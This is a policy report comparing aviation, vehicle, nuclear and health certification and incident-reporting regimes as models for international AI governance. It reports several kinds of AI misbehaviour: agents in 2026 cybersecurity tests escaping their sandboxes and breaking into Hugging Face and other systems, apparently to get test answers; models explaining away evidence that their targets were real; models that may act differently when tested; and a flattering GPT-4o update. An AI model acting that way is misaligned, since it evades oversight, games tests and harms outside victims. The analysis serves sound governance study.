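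Every other country that applies the regulation must then allow the lamp onto its market "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking" (United Nations, 2016). However, European tyre makers have complained about how the treaty works in practice, and the forum responded by restating the duty, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

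If France finds that lamps approved in Germany break the technical rules, it tells the German authority, which must warn all the other parties. Any of these parties can ban the lamps until the manufacturer fixes them. If the lamps still fail after three months, Germany must withdraw the approval, but it can take up to three more months if no other country objects.

Type approval can miss how a product behaves outside the laboratory. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut exhaust fumes only during the tests. German officials had approved many of these cars. The fraud came to light after researchers in the United States measured exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model that detects a safety test may also behave differently during it, even if nobody designed it to do so.

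### Why the United States is not a party

American car safety law relies on self-certification. The manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets federal standards and starts selling it. The government may test vehicles afterwards and order a recall. According to VDA, the German car industry association, this practice is incompatible with type approval and bars the United States from joining the 1958 Agreement.

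Self-certification does not in itself prevent the United States from joining the 1958 Agreement on vehicle regulations. The treaty describes it as an alternative to type approval, as *The 58 Agreement* (2015), from the international carmakers' association OICA, also points out. Australia belongs to the Agreement without issuing type approvals. The United States could even join and apply none of the regulations, though there would be little point. A more convincing obstacle is that, for each regulation it did apply, it would have to accept approvals from foreign authorities as an alternative to its own standards.

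The United States instead belongs to a 1998 agreement, along with China and Canada. Its parties agree on the technical content of a rule, and each then puts the rule through its own lawmaking process. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that a country may adopt all or part of a rule, or give written reasons for not adopting it. No party has to accept another's certificates.

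### The regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the forum approved identical rules for fully automated driving under both agreements. The process took about ten years, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Sidley. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations to work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

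The global rules for driverless vehicles matter for AI in general because they cover machines whose designers cannot list every situation in advance. An automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also record safety data and keep reporting on performance after the vehicle goes on sale.

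According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests. This is sensible for a car that may meet a child, a flooded road and a broken traffic light on the same trip. But two authorities can disagree about the same safety case, and under the 1958 Agreement the stricter one must normally accept the other's approval. GlobalAutoRegs reported that in September 2026 the forum was still revising its guidance for reducing such disagreements.

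Switzerland asked whether a country that only receives approved vehicles needs specialist skills. Britain's representative replied that the requirement applies only to authorities that grant approvals. A small country can therefore benefit from other countries' approvals without hiring machine learning experts. A ministry without a testing institute would want the same arrangement for AI. However, such a country could not detect a poor approval until something went wrong on its roads.

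The regulation under the 1958 Agreement is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives the parties six months to object. To stop it, more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13 of 62) would have to object. That is unlikely, since more than half of them voted in June, all in favour. Officials expect the regulation to take effect in January 2027, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026).

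At first, mutual recognition will not cover most of the vehicles concerned. The Straits Times cites an estimate of 8,000 robotaxis in private fleets in China and the United States in 2025, and neither country is bound to recognise other countries' approvals. China is already writing a national regulation with more detailed requirements. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they are a beginning and do not definitively validate the technology.

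### Nuclear safety, where states keep control

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards for nuclear plants, but they bind its members only in projects that the agency assists. Each country's own regulator licenses its plants. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its parties to keep that regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. They must also submit a report every three years for other parties to question, but the treaty has no penalties.

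A government can also invite the IAEA to send a team of foreign experts to review its regulator or one of its plants. The government decides whether to follow the team's recommendations. In 2007 one such team advised Japan to clarify how its two nuclear safety bodies divided their work. Responsibilities were still unclear when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Better-organised regulators might not have prevented the accident, but the episode shows that a peer review has little effect if the host does not act on it.

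After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention to require operators to upgrade older plants. The parties could not agree, and in 2015 they adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" usually have the agency's safeguards inspectors in mind. These inspectors account for nuclear material to check that states are not diverting it to weapons, but they do not certify that reactors are safe. The agency reports safeguards violations to the Security Council.

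| | Aviation | Vehicles, 1958 Agreement | Nuclear safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | The country that registers the aircraft | Any party that applies the regulation | The country where the plant stands |
| What the certificate covers | One aircraft or one crew member | A type of vehicle or part | One plant |
| Must other countries accept it? | Yes, if the rules behind it meet the minimum standards | Yes, if they apply the same regulation | No |
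| Who checks the authority | ICAO auditors | Other parties, when they find a faulty product | Foreign experts, if the government invites them |

Nuclear regulators have less need to recognize each other's certifications because reactors do not move between countries, although fallout can. AI models cross borders far more easily than aircraft, so aviation and vehicle certification are better templates for them.

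### What the UN's white paper concluded

The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination compared these institutions in its 2024 white paper on AI governance and found that no single model would suit AI. It recommended dividing the work among a network of bodies, using different models for different tasks. For example, it suggested the climate panel as a model for scientific assessment and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model for sharing research costs.

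The Board considered ICAO, the IAEA and the International Maritime Organization as examples of monitoring and enforcement. It thought AI regulators could learn from how these agencies staff their audits, write checklists and follow up on problems. But it saw two important differences. Governments spent decades reaching agreement on aviation and nuclear safety, while they still disagree about how safe AI has to be. AI systems are also more scattered than aircraft or fissile material, and anyone can download some of them.

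The warning about copying is sound, because an inspector can find every airliner in a country but not every copy of a downloadable model. The preference for a network deserves more scepticism, since staff from over 40 UN bodies prepared the paper and most of those bodies would have a place in the network. A network also makes it easy for each agency to assume that another is checking. The Board did not design a certificate for AI or test whether one would work.

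### Trying to certify a general-purpose model

A developer seeking a safety certificate that many countries would accept could have the model file itself certified. The file is easy to identify, but it behaves differently depending on the instructions, filters and tools used with it. Melahat Bilge Demirköz of the Panel argued in Geneva that evaluators should assess the whole system, including its tools, surroundings and users.

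Aviation regulators issue one type certificate for a jet engine and another for the aircraft that uses it. An AI regulator could likewise approve a model for developers to build on, then approve each product separately. The comparison is imperfect because a model's performance may not carry over from one product to another. A model that summarises contracts well in English may confuse medicines in Tigrinya, whereas an engine has a limited set of properties, such as thrust and resistance to bird strikes, that carry over to any aircraft that operates it within its limits. A model certificate could still record which languages the developer tested and how well the model resists attempts to misuse it.

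The product certificate would have to specify a use. "Competent human driver" is a workable benchmark because driving is one task. A health chatbot has no single human equivalent, but an authority could compare it with a telephone nurse for urgent symptoms and with a pharmacist for questions about doses. This approach, like Guide 51, suits a clinic's triage assistant much better than a public chatbot.

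The workload shows why recognition would be valuable. If people use the model for ten sensitive purposes in 20 languages, that makes 200 combinations to assess. If 50 countries each do their own assessment, the total is

10 × 20 × 50 = 10,000.

With full recognition, the number falls back to 200, and the countries could divide these among their institutes. They would still have to agree on a test for each purpose.

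The United States has no authority that approves general-purpose models, but an American developer could seek approval abroad, as Tesla does for its cars in Europe through the Dutch vehicle authority. The developer could apply in Singapore or Japan, if those countries set up such a scheme and the developer gave their experts enough access. However, developers could pick the most lenient authority, and every other country would have to accept the result. Authorities would therefore have to undergo something like ICAO's audits, with published scores, before other countries recognized their approvals.

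Paula Bogantes Zamora, who co-chaired the Geneva session for Costa Rica, suggested that before the 2027 Dialogue countries work on shared terms, comparable risk categories and tests in many languages, while building "pathways towards mutual recognition" of testing and certification. This cautious approach is realistic, because no country should accept a certificate based on a definition of "safe" that it does not share.

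### What an update does to the certificate

A certificate applies to the product that the authority examined, but some products change after they are sold. Car regulators have already had to deal with this. Since 2021 a UN regulation has required carmakers to check whether a software update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, as an update to the steering would, they need an extension of the approval. They can release an update to the music player without one.

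Developers of AI models cannot separate the steering from the music player so easily, because training can alter a model's behaviour on subjects the developer never meant to touch. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o passed its tests and still made the model flatter people. An authority could play safe and treat every new version as a new product. But doctors would need about 25,000 hours to rule out one harmful answer in 100,000 for a single mix of questions and languages, as calculated earlier. If the developer updates the model every month, that becomes

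12 × 25,000 = 300,000 hours a year,

or full-time work for about 168 doctors. And if each assessment takes longer than a month, the certified version is always one that the developer has already replaced.

Strict rules could also make people less safe. A developer that finds a dangerous fault would have to choose between keeping the certified version with the fault and releasing a corrected but uncertified one. An authority would need to allow emergency fixes and review them afterwards.

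American medical device regulators have partly solved the problem of re-approving AI devices each time they change. A manufacturer can describe in advance how it plans to change a device and which tests each new version must pass, and changes within that plan need no new approval. This suits a program that reads one kind of scan. For a general-purpose model, it would work only for a fixed set of uses, and only if the test questions stayed secret.

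Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described the broader problem in Geneva as a shift from overseeing fixed models to overseeing systems that keep changing. He proposed linking different countries' regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. A joint trial would give several regulators the same evidence before release, but that evidence would not cover how a version released six months later behaves.

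### Checking forecasts against the weather

Certification would matter less if regulators could check an AI system's answers against what happened. Celeste Saulo, head of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), told the Geneva session that weather services have built trust this way. They issue a forecast, compare it with the actual weather and score the difference. The method works equally well for AI and older computer models, and nobody has to understand how the AI reached its forecast.

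A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them:

[8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 2 × (0.8 − 0)²]/10 = 0.16

Somebody who says 50% every day would score 0.25, so the forecaster has shown some skill.

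Saulo added that a system must be shown to work separately for each place and each kind of event. In a region with four cyclone days a year, a program that never predicts a cyclone is right on 98.9% of days but is useless. Similarly, a chatbot that tells everyone with chest pain to rest might be right about most of them but miss those who need urgent care.

Hospitals can use this method for narrow predictions. If a model gives each patient a probability of returning within 30 days, the hospital can calculate a score every month and quickly see the effect of any update to the model. Advice from a chatbot is much harder to check, because developers seldom hear how it turned out and because the advice, unlike a weather forecast, can change the outcome. Somebody whom a chatbot sends to hospital in time may recover completely, and the case can then look like a false alarm.

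A health service could ask a sample of users, perhaps 1,000 people who agreed to take part, whether they needed urgent care within a week of being told to stay at home. The result would be rough, since the sickest people are the least likely to reply, but it would be evidence from real use. Saulo stressed that verification needs measurements on the ground. Countries with few weather stations struggle to check forecasts, and those with poor medical records would have the same trouble with health advice.

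### Proposals for international certification

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes certifying an AI model separately for each setting, purpose and country in which it is deployed. An assessor scores each deployment from 0 to 100 on each of risk, alignment (whether the model does what people intend), effects on third parties, human control, and how well auditors can trace the model's actions. Every score must reach the threshold the country has set for that use.

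Suppose a triage assistant scores 92, 88, 85, 90 and 60, and the threshold for each score is 75. The assistant fails because it scored 60 for traceability, even though its average is 83. For uses that could endanger people, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also meet the threshold, so a score of 78 ± 5 would also fail. Successful applicants get a digital certificate with an expiry date. The authority can revoke it after a serious incident or if the model's behaviour drifts, and a hospital or an insurer can check online whether it is still valid.

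A certificate that expires, can be revoked and is tied to a particular use suits AI better than a permanent approval. The scoring is less convincing. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, yet requires a high score to pass, so the rule only makes sense if higher scores mean lower risk. More seriously, no agreed test can produce a score as precise as 85 for alignment. Digital signatures prove that nobody altered the evidence after the assessment, but they do not establish its quality.

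Peter Cihon and colleagues warned in 2021 that certification schemes commonly fail in two ways. Certificate holders may not do what the certificate attests, or they may do it without achieving the scheme's purpose. An example of the second failure would be a hospital that keeps flawless logs, as its certificate attests, of a triage assistant that misses heart attacks.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries instead of companies or models, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities. Its assessors would check whether a country's regulators hold AI developers to international standards. Member states would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

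This design avoids many of the problems with updates, because a country's certificate does not lapse whenever a developer changes a model. It also gives governments a reason to join. But the United States and China would have to let outsiders judge their regulators, and if they were left uncertified, everyone else would have to give up most of the leading models. An import ban would also be hard to enforce, since a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump.

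Aviation's certification system works partly because an airport can turn a plane away. To keep out an uncertified chatbot, a government would have to block its website and app, cut off every local product built on the model, and find the copies people have already downloaded.

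## Incident reporting and emergency response

Certification will always miss some faults, as it did with the 737 MAX. The number of people a fault harms depends on how quickly others are warned after the first failure. Aviation, nuclear power and public health have international rules for sharing these warnings, and most of these rules were adopted after disasters in which someone knew of a danger but did not warn others.

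### Accident investigation without blame

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots received no warning.

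The US government set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to their own regulator. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes the names before publishing anything. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days usually avoids a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

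Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention governs aircraft accident investigations. The country where the accident happened investigates it and must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based. Each of them may send a representative. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators must issue a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish a final one within a year. They must also investigate serious incidents involving larger aircraft, such as a near-collision between two airliners, even when nobody is hurt.

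Police and courts can still hold their own inquiries. In the United States, lawyers suing for damages may use the facts that investigators gather but not their conclusions about the cause. Airlines therefore risk less by cooperating, and bereaved families can still sue. But governments have published final reports on little more than half of recent accidents, according to the airline association IATA.

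### Nuclear notification and the severity scale

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The rest of Europe found out two days later, when a worker at a Swedish nuclear plant set off a radiation alarm, and the Soviet government confirmed the accident that evening. Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

A country must give notice of an accident that has released radioactive material, or probably will, if the release could cross a border and affect another country's radiation safety. It must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where, and then keep supplying data that help them protect people. This duty applies even if nobody abroad has been hurt and the cause is still unknown.

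A separate tool, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, helps officials explain to the public how severe an event is. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and 4 to 7 are accidents. Officials rate an event by the harm to people and the environment, the loss of control inside the plant, and the failure of safeguards. Safeguard failures count on their own, so an event that harmed nobody can still get a rating if only one safeguard remained.

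Early severity ratings are often wrong. Japan rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 on the international nuclear event scale the day after the tsunami, then raised it to 5 six days later and to 7 after a month. The IAEA advises governments not to base emergency measures on the scale. The same advice suits an equivalent scale for AI, because a company that must settle on a severity level before it can send a warning will send it late.

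### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations, which took their present form in 2005, bind almost every country. Health officials must assess an urgent event within 48 hours of hearing about it, by answering four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
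4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of finishing the assessment. It must report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza.

These questions apply even to diseases that nobody has named yet, and they set no minimum number of deaths, so three patients with a strange pneumonia could be enough. The WHO may also act on news reports and other unofficial sources. If it asks a government to confirm a rumour, the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.

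The WHO cannot punish a country that breaks these rules. On 31 December 2019 it learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a city website and a message on a disease-tracking service. It asked China for confirmation on 1 January and got a reply on 3 January. Honest reporting can also hurt a country. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days dozens of governments had restricted flights from southern Africa.

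### What AI companies have to report

Mandatory incident reporting is new in AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted it for general-purpose systems. California followed two months later.

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have complained that many of these terms are vague. "Indirectly" could cover harm to a patient who follows a chatbot's advice, but a supplier must first establish that its system probably played a part.

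The Act contains two reporting duties. Suppliers of high-risk systems report to a national authority, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this as an early warning system for harmful patterns. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems, so it will probably matter little before December 2027. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have to report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines in days and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents to be reported. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

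California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three states define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies four kinds. Three require actual harm, with thresholds ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

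The OECD has a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria, seven of which are mandatory for anyone who uses it. Governments can build the framework into their own rules, but it does not itself require anyone to report. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from news stories. Volunteers and editors run the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone.

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline |
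|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, Annex 13 | An accident or serious incident | The country where it happened | The other countries involved, and usually ICAO | With minimum delay |
| Nuclear notification convention | A release that could affect another country | The country responsible for the plant | The IAEA and countries at risk | Immediately |
| International Health Regulations | Yes to two of the four questions | The country where it happened | The WHO | 24 hours after an assessment of up to 48 hours |
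| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | The supplier | A national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act and Code, general-purpose models | A serious incident, including a serious cyber breach | The developer | The AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cyber breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The developer | The state's emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
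| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | The developer | A state office | 72 hours |
| OECD reporting framework | Harm from AI, or a plausible risk of it | Whoever adopts the framework | Whoever the adopting body chooses | None |
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near-harm involving AI | Anyone | The public | None |

In the three older regimes, governments warn other governments or an international body. Incident reports under every AI regime go only to one national, state or EU office, or to a website that no official has to read.

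### The 2026 cybersecurity test incidents

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered other companies' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Developers are supposed to isolate such tests from outside systems because the usual safeguards are turned off.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity among OpenAI's agents, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In July the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to the local news site Mission Local.

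Hugging Face discovered the breach itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, the broadcaster KQED reported. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 21 July. Its later investigation found that the agents had also reached a customer of another technology company and a user's account at a third company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal prototype that the company never intended to release.

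The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the review on 23 July, identified three incidents the next day, contacted the three victims on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic initially managed to reach two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. In August, it found a fourth incident that had gone undetected since January.

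More cases emerged over the following weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute reported one from its own testing on 4 August, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September the European Commission said it was investigating an episode in May in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took over a German website (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

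More of these cases became known through publicity than through any legal duty to report. Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, which led OpenAI to come forward, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search test records it might not otherwise have checked. Near-miss reporting in aviation is meant to prompt this kind of checking and disclosure. But here it depended on Hugging Face, a technology company with good security staff, noticing the attack and choosing to publish.

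Anthropic also revised its first explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away strong evidence that their targets were real, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Publishing quickly was still right, because the victims had to secure their systems. The revision is a good argument for requiring a short early notice and a full report later, as aviation rules and the EU Code do.

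### Which rules required a report

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency office said that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting, Mission Local reported. Nobody had died and the damage was far below $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena think the deception category might have applied, but all its conditions were open to dispute. They point out that officials often need a report before they can tell whether a model deceived anyone, yet the law requires a finding of deception before it requires a report. OpenAI has since asked California for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

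The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill that two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, names the breach as an example but might not have required a report of it either. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's text is dated three days before Hugging Face's announcement.

The EU had the best claim. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the company was legally required to do so, but warns that the law may not cover future incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this puts the tests outside the regulator's authority. The exemption does not cover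 tests in real-world conditions, so the AI Office could argue that a test becomes a real-world test when it reaches a real company. No court has decided whether a test can become a real-world test by accident.

If the Code's five-day limit for cyber breaches applied, Anthropic would have had until 29 July to report the three incidents it found on 24 July. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as Constantin relates. In another case, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in touch with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the law is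 unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

Older laws require the victim to report an incident. Under the EU's data protection law, a company that loses control of people's data must tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. In the worst of Anthropic's cases, a model accessed several hundred rows of real data in a database. If the data described people in the EU, the victim could not have reported the breach as required before Anthropic contacted it, because it did not know that anyone had broken in.

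The only reporting duty that arguably crossed a border was the one American companies owed to the AI Office in Brussels. No rule obliged the US government to warn any other government, or the AI Office to warn Australia or Kenya. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows, but does not require, the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators once they have signed confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision.

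The older regimes would have treated the breach differently. By aviation's standards it was at least a serious incident, so independent investigators with legal powers would have taken it over. Instead, OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR broad access for an initial eight weeks, with its staff free to share confidential information. The terms are generous, but the companies set them and could have offered less.

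The breach would have received a rating under the nuclear scale's reasoning because containment failed, even though no one was injured. It would also have met two of the health regulations' criteria, which is enough to require notification, because it was plainly unexpected and an agent loose on the internet can spread to other countries. If OpenAI had passed on the 27 June alert the same day, the 48 hours for assessment and 24 hours for notification would have ended on 30 June, more than two weeks before Hugging Face's announcement. But staff who saw no reason to stop the test would have been unlikely to contact a ministry. A reporting rule can provide early warning only if it covers suspicious events as well as confirmed ones.

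### Who acts on a warning

A warning is useful only if someone can respond to it. A second nuclear convention, adopted in 1986, lets a country ask others for help through the IAEA, which staffs an emergency centre around the clock. The WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency and recommend how countries should respond. No international body has either role for AI.

Most countries already have a computer emergency response team, whose specialists warn organisations about attacks on computers and help them recover. Hundreds of these teams belong to an international forum called FIRST, founded in 1990, and exchange warnings informally every day. A team in Canberra could have learned which systems the agents had reached, and checked its own, without a new treaty. The teams would be much less help with a chatbot that gives wrong doses, because they have no medical staff and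 there is no intruder to remove.

Someone must also be able to stop a model in an emergency. The European Commission can already order a developer to withdraw one in the EU, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. Hospitals that rely on a model would need their fallbacks ready before anyone gave such an order.

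### Proposals at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists what the four invited speakers wanted:

- Yoshua Bengio of the Panel called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one.
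- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, accurate systems to report and classify incidents, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents significant to global security.
- Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted companies to have to share the full record of what an agent did.

The chief executives of two companies whose models had caused the incidents were thus asking for more reporting. Both have an interest in a common rule, since it would also bind competitors that now stay silent. But they differ on what should be reported. Amodei's threshold of global security would probably exclude the four incidents at his own company, while Delangue's proposal would have given outsiders all of their records.

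Governments disagreed more. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report for Xinhua's Chinese service, said that the French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, urged countries to write rules together within the UN, while Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls. A reporting rule could satisfy both, because a country that reports an incident still decides how to regulate its companies. In Geneva, Costa Rica had already asked for "interoperable incident reporting" before the 2027 Dialogue, meaning that one country's reports should be readable in another's system.

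Agreeing on a definition will take some work. California's definition would exclude all of the summer's incidents, while the OECD's is wide enough to include a chatbot's insult. One way round this, based on the health regulations, is to agree on a few questions for assessing incidents and a short list of events that always count. For AI, the list might include a model getting out of a test environment, the theft of a leading model, and a fault that forces a developer to withdraw a model in several countries.

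### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have moved faster on their own. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that, after a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation calls the deal "narrow".

A narrow deal between these two countries is worth having because each government might mistake a runaway agent from the other side for a deliberate attack. There is a precedent in the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Both governments could see that this was useful without trusting each other much.

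The record of crisis lines between Washington and Beijing is less encouraging. After the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call. An incident channel would need staff on both sides with orders to answer, and the two governments would have to agree in advance on examples of what to report. It would also leave out other countries, so a call to Beijing would not help Australia when an American company's AI agent enters an Australian database.

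### Secrecy, lawsuits and attackers

Companies worry that a report will expose trade secrets, and legislators have taken the concern seriously. California requires large developers to send its emergency office a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The statute, reproduced on the legal site CounselStack, limits access to these reports to staff who specifically need them.

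Confidential reporting protects secrets but can also keep a warning from people who could act on it. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports of dangerous behaviour are of little use to a state agency that lacks the authority or experts to respond. They propose letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, which would preserve most of the lesson while hiding whose model was involved. But because there are only a few leading developers, readers could often guess which company it was.

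Lawsuits are a more serious deterrent to reporting, because a candid report may become the plaintiff's strongest evidence. The Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This helps, but a court could still use the facts in the report. Aviation's compromise looks better, since it keeps the investigators' conclusions out of damages cases and leaves the facts available to both sides. A general amnesty for companies that report would go too far, because it would take away the legal claim of the families in the homework app example, who already struggle to get evidence.

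Attackers may also learn from reports. This risk is greatest under Delangue's proposal to share full records, since the complete record of a successful break-in is close to a set of instructions. Anthropic released one lightly redacted record and held back the rest to protect the victims. Software companies have handled a similar problem for years. A researcher who finds a security hole tells the maker privately, often allows 90 days for a repair, and then publishes. An AI incident rule could similarly require that the victims and a response team get full details at once, and that a public account follow after the repair.

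Not disclosing a weakness also helps attackers who already know about it, because they can keep using it while potential victims remain unaware. Other developers did not check their own tests until OpenAI had spoken publicly.

### Harms that nobody reports

Any reporting system misses most of what happens, and the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. If a country has 1,000 AI incidents in a year and companies report 5% of them, it receives 50 reports. If better safeguards halve the incidents while a new law raises the reporting rate to 20%, the next year brings

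500 × 0.20 = 100 reports.

A country can halve its number of AI incidents and still see reports double if a much larger share of incidents is reported. If officials publicly rank companies by number of reports, companies will soon start reporting less.

A more basic gap in the AI rules is that they require companies to report only individual grave events. A model that gives 10,000 harmful answers a week may not cause any single event grave enough to report, so the small cases that would add up to a pattern go uncounted. For example, nobody had to report the flattering version of GPT-4o.

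Drug regulators have faced this problem since thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960. In 1968 the WHO began to pool reports of suspected side effects from different countries, and its database in Uppsala, Sweden, now holds tens of millions. A doctor who sends one in does not have to prove that the drug was responsible. Analysts look for drugs with an unusually large share of reports about one problem:

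Reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention the problem ÷ share for all other drugs

The same sum would work for chatbots. If 40 of 2,000 reports about one model concern a wrong dose, and 50 of 10,000 reports about all the others do, the ratio is

(40/2,000) ÷ (50/10,000) = 0.02 ÷ 0.005 = 4.

Drug regulators often treat a ratio of two or more, based on at least three cases, as a reason to look closer. A high ratio is not proof, because a news story about one chatbot can produce a burst of reports about it. But the ratio can be calculated without knowing how many conversations took place, and it can combine two or three cases from each of 40 countries. Doctors would have to ask patients which chatbot they had used and when, because the developer may have changed the model since then.

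## What the Global Dialogue can and cannot do about the gaps

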